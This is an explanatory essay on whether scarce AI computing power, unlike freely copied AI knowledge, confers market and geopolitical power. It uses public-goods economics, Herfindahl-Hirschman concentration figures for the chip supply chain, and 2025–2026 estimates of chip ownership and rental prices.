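# Scarce computing power and freely copied knowledge: what the contrast means for AI developers' power and for regulation

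## The inputs to advanced AI and the argument built on them

Companies make advanced AI systems by running enormous calculations on large amounts of data. The capacity to do those calculations, and the chips that supply it, are usually called compute. Chips are physical goods that someone has to manufacture, house and power, and a chip working on one company's calculation can't work on another's at the same time. The methods that determine what the chips calculate, by contrast, are information, and a competent engineer can learn many of them from published papers. Many writers on AI policy infer from this contrast that whoever controls compute controls AI, or at least the most capable AI, and that governments wanting a say in the technology should start with the chips.

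### Making and running a model

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ben Buchanan describes machine learning in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He calls data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad." The data are largely text, code and images, and the algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for training it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues add a fourth input, the people with the skill to combine these three.

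Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a model with around 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained it for days on high-performance computers to predict the next word in a passage. Some of the text it produced struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human. GPT-3 is small and weak by 2026 standards, but developers still use the same basic method.

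Those adjustable numbers are the model's weights. They start out random, so the model's first guesses are gibberish. During training, the chips take a passage, compute the model's guess at the next word, compare it with the actual next word, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this across the whole body of data. The whole process is called a training run, and developers measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. More weights and more data require more operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 with 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert report. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example on human ratings of its answers. The result is a file of weights,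 and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

Running the model, called inference, also takes chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy may need only a few dozen, but a popular service runs a great many copies at once, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a company that received both the methods and the finished weights for free would still need chips to serve customers and to find out what to build next.

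### Owners and tenants

AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. They sit by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with their own high-capacity power supply, cooling and fast networks between the machines. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. On this measure, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. These chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as 1.5 million American homes use.

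A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These are cloud providers, companies that own or lease data centres and sell time on the machines. The largest owners of data centres are called hyperscalers, a term that usually means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and sometimes Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of hyperscalers and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, presumably run mostly on their parents' chips. The two laboratories don't get all of those chips, because the parents have other uses for them and Google also has outside customers.

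Companies that rent computing power to AI developers often compete with them. Google develops the Gemini models and rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceX trains a model called Grok in its Colossus data centres, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity in the same complex to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

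Computing power costs more under short leases. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By then the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic also wants its own data centres.

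### The argument

Writers state the argument in many versions, usually with a step or two left implicit. Written out, it has three premises.

1. Compute is scarce and in few hands.
2. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads cheaply.
3. Capability at the frontier depends on compute, so shared knowledge does not close the gap between those who have a lot of it and those who have little.

From these premises people draw one or more of the following conclusions.

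1. Compute confers market power on the companies that control it.
2. States can use chips as leverage over rival states.
3. Regulators who want to influence AI should act on compute.

The claim that computing power is scarce has the most visible support. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The claim that knowledge is freely copied is vaguer, because "knowledge" can mean published methods, trained model weights, or the unwritten skill of people who have done the work before, and there is no reason to expect all of these to spread at the same speed.

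The argument rests mainly on the claim that capability depends on compute, as a simple example shows. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has ten thousand. Someone publishes a method that gets the same result from half the compute, and both adopt it. Each can now do what used to take twice as many chips, two million for the first and twenty thousand for the second, so the ratio between them is still a hundred to one. In symbols, effective compute is E = A × C, where C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. If two developers share the same A, then E₁/E₂ = C₁/C₂ whatever the value of A.

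That argument is valid, but the ratio matters only if extra effective compute keeps producing noticeably better models, and only to someone who cares about who is ahead. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, separate relative from absolute capability. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, so more people reach it, while the very best models stay with a few developers for as long as scaling up keeps improving them. The arithmetic is therefore a roughly reliable guide for someone worried about who leads the industry, but not for someone worried about one particular dangerous ability, since that ability sits at a fixed level and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. It may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took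 less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took.

The conclusions also depend on assumptions beyond the premises, so one can accept all the premises and still reject any of the conclusions. Scarce chips give their owner market power only if customers have no alternative, and since developers mostly rent their chips, it is not obvious whether the power belongs to the developer or to the company it rents from. A state can use chips as leverage only if the supply runs through territory or companies it can command and its rival cannot make, smuggle or rent substitutes. To regulate AI through chips, a regulator has to be able to find them and learn something about how they are being used.

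### From a neglected input to a policy programme

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) is an early full treatment of the subject. Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that reports on AI mentioned computing power only as what had made recent breakthroughs possible. He thought it also shaped who controlled the technology. Hardware and its production, he wrote, are more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor, and harder to shield from governance. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role.

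In Hwang's account, the barriers to entering the field in 2018 were data and talent, but some new techniques replaced data with compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no records of human games. If that approach spread, companies rich in compute could move into industries where they had no data, and Hwang expected consolidation to follow. Most people who argue that compute leads to market power now rely much more on the size of training runs. Evidence about that size was only starting to circulate in 2018, when VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported an OpenAI analysis that found the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012.

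Hwang also doubted that the leverage from chips would last. He noted that methods that learn from fewer examples might reduce the need for compute, and that worry about access to hardware could spur people to find such methods. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use chips as leverage, because a country that loses access to them has a strong reason to learn to do without them.

By 2019 the cost of computing was worrying researchers. A New York Times story that year, which the Las Vegas Sun ran as *Experts worry about a concentration of power*, described a proposal from Oren Etzioni and his co-authors at the Allen Institute. They wanted researchers to publish the "computational price tag" of each result, so that the field would reward efficiency as well as accuracy.

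Buchanan applied the idea to rivalry between states. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he observed that policymakers paid close attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, and treated compute as a boring commodity. He saw compute as "a powerful point of leverage between nations." He joined the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. He took a more modest view of the strategy in *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a late 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, where he said that a lead in compute gives the United States time rather than safety, and that the advantage disappears unless the country also builds energy and enforcement capacity.

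Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the argument in 2024, crediting Hwang as among the first to see the point. They write that data, algorithms and trained models are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods", whereas AI hardware is tangible and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. ("Non-rivalrous" means that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else.) They also had better evidence than Hwang that compute matters at the frontier. The compute used in notable training runs had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. At that pace, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of between 35 and 90. Nearly all the rest has to come from developers spending more, which largely explains why so few of them remain at the frontier.

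Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments treat compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and call the suspicion healthy.

### Allies in the premises, opponents in the aims

People with incompatible goals now argue from the same premises. Antitrust advocates object to the concentration itself. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) treats dependence on a handful of suppliers as a competition policy problem, and the natural remedy on that view is to reduce those suppliers' control. Security hawks want to keep a concentration that favours their own side. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that China already has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and human capital,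 which leaves compute as one of the few inputs where restrictions can still preserve an American lead.

Safety researchers such as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield want public authorities to be able to see who is training the most powerful models and, where necessary, to stop them. This is easier when a few large owners hold most of the compute, so these researchers are at odds with anyone who wants ownership spread more widely. They also acknowledge that critics of concentrated power can object to the regulator on the same grounds. If compute is as important as the premises imply, an agency that decides who may use it also holds a great deal of power. Heim and colleagues write that some things "are better ungoverned" and warn of abuse by governments and regulators as well as by companies.

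## What makes a resource scarce, rival, excludable or free

People who call compute scarce and knowledge free are usually thinking of several properties at once. Five of them matter here.

- A resource is scarce if people would want more of it than exists when the price is zero.
- It is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else from using it at the same time.
- It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it at reasonable cost.
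- It is concentrated if only a few people or companies own or supply it.
- It is costly to produce if making the first unit takes a lot of money, labour or equipment.

A resource can have any of these properties without the others. Bread is rival and excludable, but it is cheap and thousands of bakeries make it. National defence is expensive and has a single supplier, yet protecting one resident does not reduce the protection others receive. Scarcity also depends on demand, so a resource can stop being scarce without changing physically.

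A government can deny chips to a rival country only if chips are excludable, whereas a company can charge high prices for them only if they are scarce, and probably only if few companies sell them. Showing that chips are expensive to make does not establish any of these conditions.

### Rivalry and excludability

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). One person's consumption of such a good, he wrote, leads to "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good." A year later he restated this as an equation, in a passage reprinted in *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions by the advocacy group KEI. If X is the total amount of a good, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts two people consume, then X = X₁ + X₂ for a private good, while X₁ = X and X₂ = X for a public good. A thousand hours of chip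 time follow the first equation, since 300 are left if one laboratory uses 700. A published training method follows the second, because every laboratory that reads the paper gets all of it.

Samuelson's definition covers only rivalry. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both rivalry and excludability, in 1969. A 1973 book that Musgrave co-wrote introduced the two-by-two table that most textbooks now use.

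| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods (clothing, cars) | Common-pool goods (fish stocks, groundwater) |
| Non-rival | Club goods (streaming services, toll roads) | Public goods (street lighting, national defence) |

These examples come from *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which lists knowledge among the public goods. It also cites work by Ostrom and Ostrom that treats both properties as matters of degree. In 1955, the economist Stephen Enke made a similar complaint about Samuelson's paper. As Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Enke pointed out that highways, libraries and hospitals serve each user better when fewer people use them. Samuelson conceded that many real cases fall between the two extremes.

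Paul Romer brought these ideas into the theory of economic growth. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) describes rivalry as purely technological, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A patent can therefore make a training method more excludable, but no law can make it rival. Rival goods are usually excludable. One exception Romer mentions is a parking space at a shopping centre, where keeping people out would cost more than the space is worth. He treats technology as non-rival and partly excludable. If companies could keep none of the benefit of their research, they would have no commercial reason to pay for it.

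His example is a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. It builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers but can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage as before. If F is output, A stands for the non-rival inputs, X for the rival ones and λ for any number above 1, then F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

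A company that sold drives for what the factory and workers cost would never recover the cost of the design. It has to charge more, which it can do only if it can stop others from using the design.

### Arrow's paradox

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that competitive markets would not produce enough invention. He observed that information often costs very little to transmit, so once it exists, it is most efficient to give it to everyone for the cost of sending it. But then nobody earns anything by producing it. If the owner tries to charge more, any single buyer can reproduce the information and sell it for less.

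Buyers of knowledge also face a difficulty, now known as Arrow's paradox. Suppose a small company has found a training method that halves the compute a model needs, and offers it to a large developer for $50 million. The developer wants to know whether the method works before paying, but once the small company explains it, the developer "has in effect acquired it without cost", as Arrow put it. Without an explanation, the developer has to guess. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might rely on the average value of similar information in the past, in which case an excellent method would sell for the price of an average one.

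Enforceable property rights would solve this, since the seller could reveal the method and still charge for its use. Arrow doubted that the law could provide more than partial protection. Using information productively tends to reveal some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins. In his example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay, and so, in principle, should another inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery. Training methods are probably even harder to protect with property rights, because outsiders often can't tell from a finished model how its developer trained it.

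Owners of ideas therefore look for other ways to get paid. *Black Box Absorption* (2025), which applies this reasoning to language models, says that the returns to an idea depend on access to complementary assets such as data, compute, specialised labour and distribution channels. A company with a good method and plenty of chips can keep the method secret and sell the resulting model, while a company without chips has to sell the method, and run into the paradox, or sell itself. The difficulty of selling knowledge thus gives an advantage to whoever already owns the scarce equipment needed to use it.

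### The inputs and outputs of AI

A GPU-hour, meaning an hour's use of one AI chip, is the clearest private good on the list. It is rival, and Sastry and colleagues explain that it is excludable because whoever has the chip controls its network connection and can unplug it. An owner who detects a hacker can lock the hacker out and regain full use of the chip, which isn't possible with a stolen file. A GPU-hour also can't be stored, so any hour the chip sits idle is lost.

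A published method is close to a pure public good. Removing the paper from the website where it first appeared doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

An unpublished method is as non-rival as a published one, since any number of teams could use it at once. It is excludable while the people who know it keep it secret, which makes it a club good. A company can publish the method at any time, but normally can't make it excludable again afterwards.

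Datasets are non-rival, and how excludable they are depends on where the data come from. Anyone with the right software can collect public web pages, but the conversations people have with a chatbot are stored on the servers of the company that runs it.

Know-how is rival, unlike the other things people call knowledge. Romer contrasts a design, which can be used in many places at once, with the ability to add, which can be used only where the person who has it is. Teaching a second person to add also takes as much work as teaching the first. An engineer's sense of why a training run is going wrong is rival in the same way. Romer presumes that such skills are also excludable, but the engineer is the one who can withhold them, and the employer can't stop the engineer from resigning. When an engineer moves to another company, the old employer loses the engineer's skill, but both companies may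 end up with any written method the engineer remembers.

A weights file is extremely expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and a million people can have the same file without getting in each other's way. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) treats a model's excludability as its developer's choice. In its theory, a developer restricts access until the extra profit from restricting it further equals what the developer would lose in future users, technology and reputation. A developer's control is incomplete even over a closed model, because the model's capability can leak through theft of the weights or through distillation, which means training another model on its answers (*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, 2026). A developer that releases the weights gives up practical control over that file, but it can still keep the data, compute and documentation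 behind the model closed (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Hosted models and idle chips

Most people use AI over the internet. They send a question, the provider's chips compute an answer, and the weights stay where they are. The model is non-rival, but every answer uses chip time that could have gone to someone else. When the provider has spare capacity, an extra user costs it little more than electricity. At busy times, extra users mean slower answers or stricter limits for everybody, as on Enke's highway.

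Zhang and Zhang represent this with a congestion point, q*, the load a service can handle. They measure how non-rival the service is as q*/(q* + Q), where Q is the number of users. If q* is 100 million and the service has 100 million users, the score is 0.5. With 300 million users it falls to 0.25, even though the model hasn't changed. The provider can raise the score again by adding chips.

Hosting also lets a developer avoid Arrow's paradox, because customers can try the model on their own work and judge it before they pay, without getting the weights. They do keep the model's answers, which makes distillation possible. Apart from that, the developer has tied the weights, which are easy to copy, to computing power, which is not, and can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

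An idle chip is still rival, because two people can't use the same hour of its time. But if only one person wants that hour, using it takes nothing from anyone else, and the only costs are electricity and some wear. In this respect, an idle chip is closer to being a free good than a secret method that a company pays guards and lawyers to protect.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out what this means for the rent on chips, the income they earn beyond what is needed to keep them in use. It considers two cases, both with a fixed stock of compute. In the first, people want a fixed amount of output, and compute is one of two inputs that can partly replace each other. The rent then falls towards zero as methods improve. In the second, the chips put a hard limit on output and people want more than the limit allows, so the rent persists for as long as the limit binds. Song's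 figures are simulations, so they don't show which case is closer to the real market. They do show that a finite stock of chips is scarce only if demand is high enough relative to what the chips can produce.

### How Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on four properties that matter to a regulator. Two of these are detectability, which is how easily an outsider can find the resource, and quantifiability, which is how easily someone can measure it.

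| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is the only one rated high on every criterion. The ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements, and several are disputable.

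The low rating for the excludability of algorithms fits published methods much better than secret ones. The paper says that developers can keep algorithms private before publication, and a footnote says that frontier developers are expected to disclose less than they used to, comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 with GPT-4. For an unpublished method, medium or even high might be more accurate, depending on how quickly such methods leak. The medium rating for trained models has a similar problem because it averages over open-weight models, which almost anyone can get, and closed ones, which few people can.

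Compute's high rating for detectability applies to large clusters. A few dozen chips running a single copy of a model are easy to miss, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that even large data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites. Developers might also learn to spread a training run over many locations. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what is running in it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI chips may share a building with ordinary computers or sit in sensitive military facilities. It also warns that authorities may have to monitor more hardware as better methods reduce the compute that dangerous systems need.

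It is easy to count chips and look up their speed, but harder to work out how much computation went into a particular model, and the developer may have reasons to dispute the answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers could claim that they spread the compute over several models, or that much of it contributed nothing useful to the final system.

The argument that compute is excludable is convincing, but it shows only that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. A government usually doesn't have the chip, so it has to act through the company that does, which may be abroad. The rating for concentration describes the chip industry as it was in 2024. Chips will always be rival, but more countries could learn to make them, which would make the supply less concentrated.

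### Whether information is a free good

Strictly, a free good is available to anyone who wants it, and using it costs nobody anything. Information about how to build AI doesn't fit that definition, because producing it takes people and a great deal of compute for experiments. Compute, the scarce resource in the usual contrast, is therefore needed to produce the supposedly free one. Keeping the information secret also costs money, and a company that publishes it may give up an advantage over its competitors.

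Arrow argued that if transmitting information cost nothing, the most efficient price for existing information would be zero. This is a claim about what the price should be, and he added that such a price gives no incentive to invest in research. Romer treats copying as costless to keep the mathematics simple, but claims only that copying a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it.

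Once somebody has written a method down or saved a model's weights, another copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the people who already have one. Producing the original is expensive, and so is keeping other people from getting it. Knowledge of how to build AI therefore spreads cheaply when developers publish it or fail to protect it. Skills that engineers have never managed to write down don't spread cheaply, and whether secret methods do depends on how well developers keep them secret.

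## How scarce computing power is and who controls it

A chip is rival and excludable wherever it is located, because using it for one task leaves less capacity for others and its owner can deny access. Market conditions at the time determine whether chips are also scarce and whether a few companies control them.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percent. Four companies with 25 percent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the index is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives large shares more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is a little under two for the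 second market. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Under their 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to each step in the production of AI, with figures as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
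| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips | top company, 86% | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | top company, 19% | about 1,150 |

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon for the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all leading-edge chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Market shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 4,174 in the table. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into a working AI chip, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, does about 90 percent of it.

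The company with 86 percent of AI chips must be Nvidia, which designs chips and has others make them. Akimitsu gives no index for this step because he has only the leading share, but that share alone would add 86² = 7,396. Concentration therefore falls less smoothly than it appears to in his headline figures. It is high from lithography to the sale of the finished chip, with design software as a partial exception, and then drops sharply among the cloud companies that buy the chips.

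The figures differ a lot in quality. Akimitsu takes his figures for packaging and design software from the research firm TrendForce, for memory from Counterpoint Research and for cloud from Synergy Research Group, and labels each by how directly it measures its target. Where a source groups small companies together, he leaves them out of the sum of squares, so his scores tend to be slightly low. For cloud, he uses share of revenue from all cloud services in place of share of installed AI compute.

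The figure for models is the weakest. It comes from a single day in July on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity there, but about a billion people use OpenAI's products, and most of them presumably never use OpenRouter. The true concentration of model use is probably well above 1,150. A second measure, based on how many frontier models each developer released in 2025, gives about 490, but it counts an unused model the same as a popular one. Akimitsu also measures concentration by country. That index is about 5,539 for the 23 frontier models released in 2026 up to July, which reflects the dominance of the United States and China, but he treats the figure as provisional because the sample is small.

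He also warns that concentration is not the same as market power. A company with a large share may be unable to raise its price if competitors can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Entry is not easy in lithography or packaging. Powerful customers are more likely to limit prices, since TSMC packages chips for a handful of very large buyers. The index also doesn't show whether a product is in short supply, because TSMC would score 8,100 in packaging even if half its packaging lines were idle.

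### Minerals and the cost of a cut-off

Chips and power equipment also depend on minerals, for which Akimitsu measures the shares of countries. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, for a score of 9,804. It also refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt (6,241), 90 percent of its rare earths (8,100) and 93 percent of its graphite (8,649), which go into batteries, magnets and other power equipment.

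Geology explains little of China's control over the supply of cobalt, graphite and gallium. China has about 1 percent of the world's cobalt reserves and a third of its graphite. Gallium has no deposits of its own, so refiners recover it while processing aluminium ore. Western plants that refine about a third of the world's alumina recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Other countries could therefore build the capacity to recover it, but this would take years, and a Chinese producer could undercut them in the meantime. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

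How much a concentrated input's price affects the cost of a product depends on the input's share of that cost, which Akimitsu calls θ. If C is the product's unit cost and p the input's price, then ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip. Doubling the price of gallium then makes the chip only 0.1 percent more expensive, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all. A country that dominates the supply of such a material can therefore do far more damage by withholding it than by charging more for it. China has restricted gallium exports since 2023.

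### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total, roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about 10 percent. That leaves about 36 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. Depending on how those three divided it, the five companies contribute between roughly 1,150 and 1,500 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of ownership. Smaller owners would add something, but the total would probably stay below 1,800, so ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated by the American antitrust agencies' standard.

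How much compute a developer uses differs from how much it owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google and Meta also use their chips for many other purposes. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta also runs large AI models for advertising and content recommendations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and other uses.

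In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five, again for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

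These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but a chip can take months to go from the factory to a working data centre. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it was two quarters, only 12 million were running and the developers used 51 percent. They therefore probably used less than half, but this is not certain, and the estimate is for a date almost a year ago. Their share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

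### How Epoch makes its estimates

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It calculates the number of chips sold from sellers' revenue and average chip prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch estimates those amounts from analysts' figures and checks them against the customers' capital spending.

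For example, analysts attributed about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Meta. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was about 11 percent. Epoch raised this share to about 13 percent for 2025, because at 11 percent Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI efforts. Epoch then runs a simulation that draws each uncertain number many times from a range of plausible values, and reports the median result and a 90 percent interval.

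The ownership data don't include chips smuggled into China, and they credit a chip to a technology company even when outside investors own part of the data centre. Epoch AI also counts a chip as sold when the manufacturer delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers.

Epoch AI's method for estimating how much computing power a developer uses varies by developer. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's figure of 1.9 gigawatts. The power figures in Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that a megawatt supports roughly 690 H100s, or about 480 newer GB200s that do the work of 1,210 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts could power the equivalent of 1.3 million or 2.3 million H100s, depending on the age of the chips. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's fleet resembles the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew, which gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's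 reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the estimate looks fairly solid.

The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how they see a competitor's capacity. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded mostly towards the end of the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. It also isn't clear whose compute it is when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, and the answer could change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

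### Shortage and rental prices in 2026

In most markets a shortage raises the price, which brings in more supply, but with AI chips this takes a long time. In November 2026, buyers faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, a closely related product. These figures come from supply-chain sources of the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Once the chips arrive, the buyer has to install them somewhere with enough electricity.

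Until supply catches up with demand, sellers can charge more and choose their customers, as they did for most of 2026. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that contracts for less than three years had almost disappeared. Large developers and hyperscalers, which can borrow more easily, had signed contracts of about five years for nearly all new capacity. A small company willing to pay the going rate for one year often couldn't find a seller, so the quoted price understated the shortage.

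Prices also rose, although hardware usually gets cheaper as it ages. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024 as newer and better chips arrived, according to Epoch AI. But the B300's hourly price rose 70 percent, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. It then fell to $7.19 by 24 November. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10 percent drop in B300 and GB300 contract prices over the month, the first monthly fall it had seen for most contracts.

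The indexes give different prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's figure four days earlier. The indexes probably cover different contracts, so the direction of change is more informative than any one price. The older B200, H100 and H200 all became more expensive that week, which would be surprising if overall demand had fallen.

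SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building three gigawatts, part of which it plans to offer on short terms. Another 300 megawatts or so became available when new American export rules forced data centres to look for replacements for foreign customers. That last part doesn't increase the world's supply, because chips became easier for some customers to get only by becoming harder for others to get. Stan reports that data centres in Asia that had planned to serve Chinese companies are now looking for American ones. On Shenzhen's grey market, a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million.

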